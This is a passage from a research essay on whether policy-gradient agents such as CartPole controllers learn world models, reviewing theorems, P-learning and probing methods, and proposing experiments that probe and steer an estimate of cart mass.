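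The bound for random policies is also looser. For a probability of 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the maximum error is about 0.11 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each combines two sequences of subgoals, instead of the thousand or so in the robot example.

He also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. The original bound guarantees nothing about the blind navigation agents, even though they were trained with PPO and receive a destination as input, because reaching one destination is a goal of depth 1, where the bound has a zero in the denominator.

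### When the environment changes instead of the goal

Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem in 2024. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which includes the direction of influence between variables.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. Suppose a lamp and a light sensor always switch on and off together. An agent can predict both from the previous state and its action without knowing whether the lamp drives the sensor or the sensor drives the lamp. If someone puts tape over the sensor, the agent needs to know that the lamp drives the sensor to predict that the lamp will still work.

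These proofs don't always apply to a policy that balances poles of many different masses. If one policy is best at every mass, the agent doesn't need to adapt, and nobody could recover the differences in mass from its behaviour.

In CartPole, a change in pole mass often doesn't call for a different policy. Packer and colleagues' memoryless agents succeeded every time with pole masses from 0.05 to 0.5 kg. With a 1 kg cart, the gain on the angle has to exceed 10.3 newtons per radian for the lightest of these poles and 14.7 for the heaviest, so a fixed gain of 40 is enough for both. In Byrd and colleagues' sorting task, the correct action does depend on mass, because heavy objects have to go left and light ones right.

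### Recovering the dynamics from action values

The good regulator theorem and its successors start from an agent's choices. Letcher and colleagues start from its action values, or Q-values, which contain more information. $Q(s,a,g)$ is the future reward that the agent expects under goal $g$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the values are exact, they satisfy the Bellman equation,

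$$Q(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\bigl[\,r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\,\bigr].$$

Here $r(s',g)$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$, $V(s',g)$ is the value of being there, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later reward.

Several goals help because the equation must hold for each of them. Suppose an action leads to room A, B or C with unknown probabilities. Under one goal, arriving in these rooms is worth 10, 5 and 0, and the agent values the action at 6.5. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit this value, but so do 0.65, 0 and 0.35. Under a second goal, the rooms are worth 0, 8 and 4, and the agent values the action at 3.2. Only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 fit both values.

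In general, an environment with random transitions requires as many goals as it has states. If each action can lead to only k known states, k − 1 goals are enough, as in the example. These results hold for almost all rewards.

To extract the dynamics from a trained network, Letcher and colleagues introduce P-learning. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the values until they fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them:

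1. Freeze the agent's Q-values and policy, and write down the reward for each goal.
2. Start with an untrained network as the candidate model.
3. Pick a goal, a state and an action, and let the candidate predict the next state.
4. Work out what the action would be worth if the prediction were right, by adding the reward in the predicted state to the agent's own discounted value for that state.
5. Compare the result with the agent's Q-value for the action.
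6. Adjust the candidate to reduce the difference, and repeat with other goals, states and actions.

When the environment is random, P-learning draws two independent predictions each time to avoid a bias in the update. It never compares the candidate's predictions with real transitions, so if the predictions are accurate, the information must have come mainly from the agent's values and the known rewards.

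### Few goals, accurate models

Letcher and colleagues first tried this in FourRooms, a grid world of connected rooms. When moves were deterministic, they needed only one goal to recover the dynamics almost perfectly. They needed four goals for a version with wind and 20 for a version with teleportation. For deterministic environments, they recommend adding a little random noise to the rewards, so that squares at the same distance from the goal no longer have equal values.

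Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned only four goals, each a point to reach with the fingertip. Its values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012. This may be because the values were wrong in a consistent way, so that neighbouring states still differed by roughly the right amounts.

The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, on three goals the agent had never been trained on. These were to reach a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular velocity at both joints. The new policies were close to optimal on the real arm for all three. The velocity result is the most striking, because no training reward had depended on velocity. The values must still have reflected it, since the arm's speed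 affects how soon it can reach a point.

They also trained networks of different widths and depths. Those that earned more reward gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The accuracy of a model therefore probably depends on the network it came from, and not on P-learning alone.

In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, four position goals were also enough for a fairly accurate model (an error of 0.0067). A second agent, trained on four velocity goals, produced almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But if the two models share most of their errors, those errors may come from something the two runs had in common, such as the extraction method.

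None of these agents learned by policy gradient. They learned Q-values and derived their actions from them, whereas PPO's usual critic averages over actions, so its values don't show which action leads where. With many goals, the policy would weight the actions differently for each goal, which might make it possible to separate the actions' effects, but that would need its own proof.

Some policy-gradient methods train a critic that values each action separately, including the method Peng and colleagues used for the robot arm and puck. P-learning could be applied to such a critic if it had learned enough different goals. Recovering the dynamics this way would show that the critic contained them, but not that the policy did. Even in Reacher, the agent couldn't pursue a velocity goal by itself. The researchers had to extract the model and train a new policy to use the information.

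### CartPole against the assumptions

These theorems give conditions under which an agent must contain a model. An agent that doesn't meet the conditions may still contain one, but the theorems don't prove that it does. Standard CartPole fails to meet the conditions in several ways.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is the easiest to apply but the least informative about the agent. At most, it justifies calling a policy a model because the push it chooses depends on the state. Wentworth's version applies only when the agent has to store information before it learns its task. In CartPole, the task never changes and each observation contains the whole state, so the agent doesn't need to store anything.

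The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a finite number of states, but CartPole's four state variables (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) are continuous. Dividing each into ten ranges would give 10,000 states, but the probabilities of the next state would then depend on where the cart and pole were within their current ranges, not only on the current state and the push. The theorem also requires a way back from every state, and a fallen pole stays down unless the restart counts as a move.

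A more basic obstacle is that a CartPole policy has no goal input. An experimenter can infer a probability from the delivery robot's first turn because that turn changes with the goal. The CartPole policy receives four numbers and returns a push, and its only goal is to keep the pole up, so the experimenter can't offer it a choice between two goals. The theorem about changed environments doesn't help either, since one policy works at many masses.

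A value-based CartPole agent would at least have the Q-values that P-learning needs, but the reward makes them almost useless for recovering a model. If the agent never drops the pole and there is no time limit, every state it visits has the same value, and so does a push in either direction, as long as the agent can still recover from it. The Bellman equation then holds for any model that keeps the cart and pole within the limits, including one with a 1 kg cart, one with a 3 kg cart, and one where the pole never moves.

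## Tests that separate solving CartPole from understanding it

The theorems about agents with many goals don't apply to CartPole, so only experiments can settle whether a CartPole agent contains a model. The experiment proposed here tests whether the agent represents the mass of the cart. A policy can balance the pole without that information, but a policy with memory could estimate it from the effect of a push. Parts of the experiment have precedents, but nobody seems to have published the whole.

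### Twenty networks in four groups

Train five networks with PPO, from different random starting weights, in each of these groups:

- memoryless, with a cart that always weighs 1 kg
- memoryless, with a new mass between 0.5 and 3 kg in every episode
- recurrent, with a cart that always weighs 1 kg
- recurrent, with a new mass between 0.5 and 3 kg in every episode

All other constants keep their default values. The recurrent policies also receive their previous push as an input. Five networks per group is a small sample, but if all five in one group score higher than all five in another, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 252. The network is the right unit to count because a thousand episodes from one network are weak evidence of what another training run would produce.

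Earlier work has varied CartPole's constants. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023), for instance, trained policy-gradient agents on CartPole with pole masses from 0.1 to 2 kg. The cart's mass is a better choice for this experiment because it is easier to detect. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing experiments, includes a cart-pole task in which a push from rest reveals the cart's mass and the pole's length, but nothing about the pole's mass until the pole tilts. In Gymnasium's equations, the pole's mass has a small effect even at rest.

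### Reward at untrained masses

The easiest test is to run all twenty networks on carts of 0.25, 5 and 10 kg, but it separates the two explanations poorly. A fixed rule can balance the pole over a wide range of masses, so a policy may score 500 on all three carts whether it estimates the mass or only maps observations to actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control with Active Uncertainty Reduction* found that small changes in the masses of the cart and pole did not affect a CartPole controller at all, and the agents that Lu and colleagues trained with an information bottleneck coped with far larger changes in force and pole length.

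Low scores are also hard to interpret, because some episodes are lost whatever the agent has learned. On a 25 kg cart, a 10 N push can't save a pole that starts at rest leaning more than about 0.041 rad, and episodes can start with a lean of 0.05 rad. The experimenter should therefore compare each score with the score of a controller that is given the true mass.

The most useful comparison is between the two groups that trained on varied masses. Standard CartPole has no sensor noise that memory could help filter out, so if the recurrent networks did better on unfamiliar carts, a plausible reason would be that they estimate the mass. But recurrent networks are harder to train, so equal or worse scores wouldn't show that they don't estimate it.

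### A probe for mass over time

To look for the estimate directly, the experimenter records several thousand episodes with one hand-written controller and masses from 0.5 to 3 kg. The experimenter then replays the same observations and pushes through all twenty networks, so that differences in behaviour don't affect the comparison, and stores the networks' hidden activations. Finally, the experimenter trains a linear probe to predict the mass from the activations and tests it at each time step of new episodes.

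The recordings need to include carts of different masses, even for networks trained only on 1 kg carts. If every recorded cart weighed 1 kg, a probe could output "1 kg" regardless of the activations and make no errors. The usual score for such a probe, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in mass that its predictions account for, so it is undefined when the mass doesn't vary.

A memoryless network has no information about the mass beyond what the current observation contains, so its probe should do no better than a similar probe that receives the four observed numbers. If a recurrent network estimates the mass, its probe should do no better than guessing at the first step, improve sharply after the first push or two, and stay accurate even when the current observation gives no clue to the mass. The experimenter should also train a probe for the reciprocal of the total mass, because the cart's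 acceleration depends on that quantity and a network might store it in a form from which a linear probe can't recover the mass itself.

If heavy carts fail sooner, mostly light carts remain late in the recordings, so a single probe trained on all steps could predict mass from how long the episode has lasted. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solves a similar problem in language models by shuffling the labels among examples at the same position in a sequence. In CartPole, one would shuffle the masses among episodes at the same step and train a second probe on them. That probe can still use elapsed time, so only the first probe's advantage over it counts as evidence that the agent encodes mass.

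### How probes mislead

A probe is itself a trained predictor, so with enough capacity it can learn a task that the experimenter wants to attribute to the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with a language network. One set of probes predicted each word's part of speech from the network's activations. Another set predicted labels that were chosen at random but kept the same for every occurrence of a word, so these probes could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

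| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on labels that have nothing to do with language. The large probe scored almost the same as the linear one on the real task, but did nearly as well on the unrelated labels. Shrinking the hidden layer increased selectivity, but dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, didn't reliably help.

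For CartPole, one could divide the range of each of the four observed numbers into five parts, giving 625 cells, and assign a random "mass" to each cell. A probe that predicts these random masses well is memorising observations, so its success with real masses deserves less trust.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, objects that the random labels make an unnatural task whose best solution is pure memorisation. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and claims that this needs less probe tuning.

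Even a well-chosen probe can find information that doesn't help the network with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from pretrained word representations. With random initial representations, accuracy fell to about 63% in both conditions, which is still above chance.

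In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the correct answer, but probes still detected it well above chance, though less accurately in networks with fewer hidden units. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probe result can be more informative than a positive one.

In CartPole, the recurrent networks trained only on 1 kg carts serve as the same control. Estimating the cart's mass could not have helped them during training, because the mass never varied. If a probe predicts mass as accurately from these networks as from the ones trained on varied masses, the varied training didn't produce the estimate.

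The test should also include five untrained recurrent networks, because the mass may be readable from them too, as win and loss counts were from untrained bandit players.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used such controls when probing two networks trained to simulate Atari games. In Breakout, a linear probe on one of them, IRIS, predicted the ball's horizontal position with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Probes on raw pixels, on an untrained network and on shuffled labels all had negative scores, worse than always guessing the average. But the paddle's position could be read almost perfectly from both the raw pixels (0.9989) and IRIS (0.9994). By the standard of Li and colleagues, only the ball's position could count as learned. These networks were trained explicitly to predict, so Zhang's results aren't evidence about policy gradients, but the same controls can be applied directly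 to policy-gradient agents.

### Making the cart seem heavier

Even if the probe passes all these controls, the experimenter has to change the estimate to find out whether the policy uses it. Naderi and colleagues could edit their critic's input, but the cart's mass isn't an input in CartPole, so the experimenter has to change the estimate inside the memory.

If the probe computes its estimate as $\hat m = w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$, then

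$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

raises the estimate by exactly $\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to 2 kg should make a 1 kg cart look to the rest of the network like a 3 kg cart, provided that the network uses the same direction as the probe.

The experimenter needs to know how the push ought to change before looking at the result. To find out, they can take pairs of recordings that reach nearly the same observation on carts of 1 and 3 kg, and measure how the network's probability of pushing right differs between them. Shifting the encoded mass should produce a similar difference. In the standard game this difference may be close to zero nearly everywhere, because either push is usually good enough. The most likely result is therefore that the experimenter can read the mass from the network, but changing it hardly affects the policy. That result would be specific to this task and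 wouldn't show that such agents can't use a mass estimate.

The test becomes more informative if the agent can choose how hard to push, as in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, and loses a little reward for pushing harder. This version would require training new groups of networks. For the simplified pole, if the cart's position doesn't matter, the rule that steadies the pole with the least squared force has a gain on the angle of $2Mg$, twice the minimum for stability. If the pole is at rest and leaning 0.05 rad to the right, this rule gives a push of about 1.1 N for a 1 kg cart and 3.0 N for a 3 kg cart. Shifting the estimate of the cart's mass from 1 to 3 kg should therefore nearly triple the push. The effect should then fade as the real cart's movements provide new evidence that it weighs 1 kg.

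The probe's direction could also capture the pole's angle, since a larger lean calls for a harder push too. Repeating the shift with the pole leaning left would tell the two apart. A heavier cart needs a harder push toward whichever side the pole leans, whereas a change in the apparent angle would move the push in the same direction in both cases.

Random shifts of the same size are an essential control, because any large enough disturbance can change what a network does. Zhang shifted activations along the probes' directions and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the size of the shift and the change in the network's predictions. This is weaker evidence that the network uses those directions than the high correlation suggests, because Zhang doesn't report a comparison with random directions and measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball appeared where the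 shift should have put it.

### Predicting the next state

An estimate of mass is only part of a model of the dynamics. We can test for the transition rule by freezing each network and training two small predictors on its activations, one for pushes to the left and one for pushes to the right. Each predicts the four numbers in the observation that follows the push. The recordings should include pushes the policy would not choose, because a world model has to cover those too.

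This test is useless when the cart's mass is constant, because CartPole's physics near the vertical is simple enough for a linear predictor to learn from the current observation without using the network.

When the masses vary, the next state depends partly on them, and the current observation doesn't reveal them. In the earlier example of a push from rest, the pole's angular velocity was −0.293 rad/s on a 1 kg cart and −0.099 rad/s on a 3 kg cart. If the two carts are equally common, the best guess without knowing the mass is −0.196, which is wrong by 0.097 rad/s every time. A network that only maps the current observation to a push can't reduce that error. If the activations carry a good estimate of the mass, the error should drop towards zero once the agent has seen the effect of a push.

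Success would not show whether the network or the predictor had learned the physics. The network might supply only the mass, and the predictor might learn from its own training data how mass affects motion.

It helps to train the predictors on some masses and test them on others, and to limit their training data, say to 50 examples. If the network has already done most of the computation, its predictor should need far fewer examples than one that receives the last two observations and the push between them, which together determine the mass. The comparison should also include predictors on untrained networks.

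### A new goal for the cart

Psychologists have long changed an animal's goal to test whether it can foresee the results of its actions. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe the standard procedure in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. An animal learns to press two levers, each of which delivers food of a different flavour. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and lets the animal press the levers again without delivering any food. An animal that connects each lever with its food should now avoid the lever for the unattractive flavour, while one that has learned only how worthwhile each lever is should treat both alike.

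In CartPole, the new goal could be to hold the cart 1 m to the right of the centre while balancing the pole. The trained policy has no input for a goal, but the experimenter could subtract 1 m from the position reading. A policy that normally keeps the cart at the centre will then hold it at the new point, because the physics is the same everywhere on the track. Passing the test this way would not show that the policy predicts anything, since the rule with four fixed weights described earlier would also pass, and it contains no predictor.

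Another option is to freeze the network and train a new output layer for the new goal. A network with useful information about the dynamics should then learn faster than an untrained one, but a network that only computes a good balancing signal might too, since the new task also requires balancing.

A stricter test allows no practice on the real cart. The experimenter would use the next-state predictors as a simulator, train a new policy inside it to reach the set point, and then try that policy on the real cart, much as Freeman and colleagues did with their filler. If the network had learned only a mapping, its activations would add nothing to the simulator beyond what the observations provide. If a simulator built on the trained network's activions produced better policies than those built on raw observations or on untrained networks, the network would contain information useful for a new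 goal. The experimenter would have done the planning, however, so this wouldn't show that the agent itself can pursue the goal.

### One push to reach a mark

The most direct test is a task in which no fixed action works for every mass. The agent first balances the pole for one second, which gives it a chance to estimate the mass. The simulator then removes the pole, stops the cart at the centre, and lets the agent apply a single push of any strength for one time step. Two seconds later, the cart has to be at a mark 0.4 m from the centre.

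A push of $F$ newtons for 0.02 s gives a cart of mass $m$ a speed of $0.02F/m$. The track has no friction, so after two seconds the cart has travelled

$$x = 2 \times \frac{0.02\,F}{m} = \frac{0.04\,F}{m},$$

and it reaches the mark if $F = 10m$. An agent that can't tell the carts apart has to use one push for all of them. If masses of 1, 2 and 3 kg are equally common, the push with the smallest average squared miss is about 13.5 N.

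| Cart mass | Correct push | Position after a 13.5 N push | Position if the agent overestimates the mass by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 10 N | 0.54 m | 0.44 m |
| 2 kg | 20 N | 0.27 m | 0.44 m |
| 3 kg | 30 N | 0.18 m | 0.44 m |

We can also infer the agent's estimate of the cart's mass from its push, without a probe. If an agent aiming for the mark pushes with 22 N, it is treating the cart as if it weighed 2.2 kg. Richens and colleagues likewise recover information from an agent's choices. Such methods work even when nobody can inspect the activations.

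The existing networks can only choose left or right, so they need a new output for the strength of the push. If the experimenter trains only this output and freezes the rest of the network, success on new masses shows that ordinary balancing had already produced a usable estimate of the mass. Untrained recurrent networks with the same kind of output again serve as the control, because the output layer might be able to extract the mass even from the memory of a network with random weights.

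If the frozen networks fail, the experimenter can train new recurrent networks on the whole task, both balancing and pushing, with reward for ending near the mark. Success would show that policy-gradient training can produce an estimate of mass when the reward depends on it. Comparing the frozen and fully trained networks would help test whether agents model their environment only as far as the reward requires.

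A lookup table could still imitate this behaviour by linking each observed jump in velocity to a suitable push. The experimenter can make this harder by giving the agent the mark's position as an input and testing it on marks it never trained on. With the mark at 0.6 m, the correct pushes become 15, 30 and 45 N. An agent that hits new marks with new masses must combine position and mass roughly as the physics does, although only for this kind of movement.

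*Poke and Strike* (2025) similarly splits robot tasks between two policies. A recurrent policy trained with PPO first explores an object to identify its physical properties, and a second policy then uses them, for instance to strike a puck. The paper also includes a CartPole example with cart and pole masses from 0.1 to 10 kg. But the system has a dedicated estimator of physical properties, so it can't show whether a policy would learn to estimate them from reward alone.

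### The inductive-bias test

Another approach tests what a network learns easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive-bias probe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They fine-tune copies of a trained network on many small artificial datasets in which the correct answer depends only on the true state of the world, then examine how each copy generalises to new inputs. If the network is organised around the true state, its copies should give similar outputs for inputs that represent the same state, and should be able to give different outputs for inputs that represent different states.

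In their main example, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets based on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, its outputs often differed for very similar states and were often similar for very different ones.

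They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and a different formula for each of the other four samples. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a predictor that was given the true state.

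A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass when the sun is much heavier, so the recorded positions may have contained little information about the planet's mass, which the formula includes. That could explain some of the errors, but not the failure to find a consistent effect of distance, which can be inferred from the positions.

The transformer in the orbit experiment contains enough information to predict where planets will be, and in that respect it has a model of the transitions, but it fails to apply that information to related questions. A CartPole network could likewise pass a next-state prediction test and fail to support a new goal.

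Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that predict legal Othello moves to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong but still produced one with exactly the right legal moves. They seemed to group together boards that allowed the same moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.71 without training and 0.70 with it for treating equal boards alike. Its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.84 without training to 0.62 with it.

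A policy might similarly group together situations that call for the same push. To check, one could fine-tune copies of the CartPole networks on small datasets whose labels depend on the mass and the state, such as whether the cart's momentum exceeds some value. If the copies keep confusing light and heavy carts that call for the same push, the network is organised around actions more than physics. However, this test may miss information that the network contains but a short round of fine-tuning doesn't bring out.

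### The two-step task

An agent can also act as if it were planning when it isn't, as a much-studied choice task shows. In the version used by *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the player picks one of two buttons. The left button leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and which is which changes between episodes.

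Suppose the player presses left, ends up in room B by the rarer route, and wins. A simple learner presses left again because left was followed by a win, while a planner that knows where the buttons lead presses right, the more likely route back to room B. Researchers therefore check whether the player switches buttons after a rare transition leads to a win. *Learning to reinforcement learn* trained a recurrent network with the model-free method A2C, and the network behaved like the planner. The paper cautions that other interpretations are possible, citing Akam and colleagues.

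Akam and colleagues simulated players that imitate the planner without predicting where a button leads. One needs only four rules: after a win in room A press left, after a win in B press right, after a loss in A press right, and after a loss in B press left. Like the planner, this player switches buttons after a win by the rare route. Another player keeps a running estimate of which room is more likely to give a win and always presses the button associated with that room. It represents the present state but doesn't compute the consequences of pressing either button.

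The real planner may not earn more reward than its imitators. In a simplified version of the task, where the better room changed every 50 trials, the planner won 64.9% of the time and a simple learner 59.4%. The four rules win about 60% of the time, calculated from the task's probabilities. The player that tracks the better room did not differ significantly from the planner. In the original version of the task, even the simple learner matched the planner (55.8% against 55.7%), and *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brings no benefit there.

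The standard analysis can mistake even the simple learner for a planner. In the simplified task, this learner produced the planner's pattern although it ignored which route it had taken. This happened because it usually already strongly preferred the better button when it chose it. Choosing that button also made a win by the common route more likely, so the learner tended to repeat its choice after such wins. The false pattern disappeared when Akam and colleagues accounted for whether each choice had been the better one.

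Only the last trial affects the choices of the player with four rules, so looking further back than one trial identifies it. The player that tracks the better room is harder to distinguish from the planner. Akam and colleagues could do so by fitting models of both to 10,000-trial sessions, but they expect this to be harder with real subjects. They also suggest occasionally reversing where the buttons lead. A fixed link between the better room and a button then stops working, while a planner can learn the new transitions. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* later used a version of the task with these reversals.

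*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) also tested artificial agents on a task with reversals, but gave them a signal showing which arrangement was in force. The signal weakens the precaution, because a table with eight rules instead of four can then imitate the planner. Moving the mark in the single-push task serves the same purpose as an unsignalled reversal, since it breaks a fixed link between the evidence and the best action.

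### Which result would support which conclusion

The table lists the conclusions the CartPole tests would support. "Controls" are the untrained networks, the networks trained only on 1 kg carts, and similar probes or predictors on the raw observations.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| High reward at untrained masses, with no other positive result | The policy tolerates different masses. A fixed mapping is enough to explain it. |
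| Mass is readable from a memoryless network, but equally readable from the four observed numbers | The observations correlate with the mass. The network has added nothing. |
| Mass is equally readable from trained and untrained recurrent networks | The memory preserves traces of the past. Training need not have produced an estimate. |
| Mass is more readable after training on varied masses than in any control, but shifting it doesn't affect the push | The network contains an estimate of the mass. There is no evidence that the policy uses it in this task. |
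| Shifting the estimate changes the push as a heavier cart would, and random shifts don't | The policy uses an estimate of the mass. It may still lack the transition rule. |
| Activations predict the next state better than the controls, for both pushes and for new masses | The network contains information about the dynamics. Part of the transition rule may be in the predictor. |
| A frozen network with a new output makes the single push correctly for new masses and marks, and the controls fail | Balancing has produced an estimate that supports a new task. |
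| Only networks trained on the single-push task succeed at it | Policy-gradient training can produce an estimate when the reward requires one. Balancing alone didn't produce a usable one. |
| Next-state prediction, the new cart position and the single push all succeed where the controls fail, and shifting the estimate changes the push correctly | The agent has a usable model of at least part of the dynamics, and solving the task has led to some understanding of it. |
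| Every test for a model fails, although the agent balances the pole at all masses | A mapping is the best explanation, unless the network stores the information in a form that these tests miss. |
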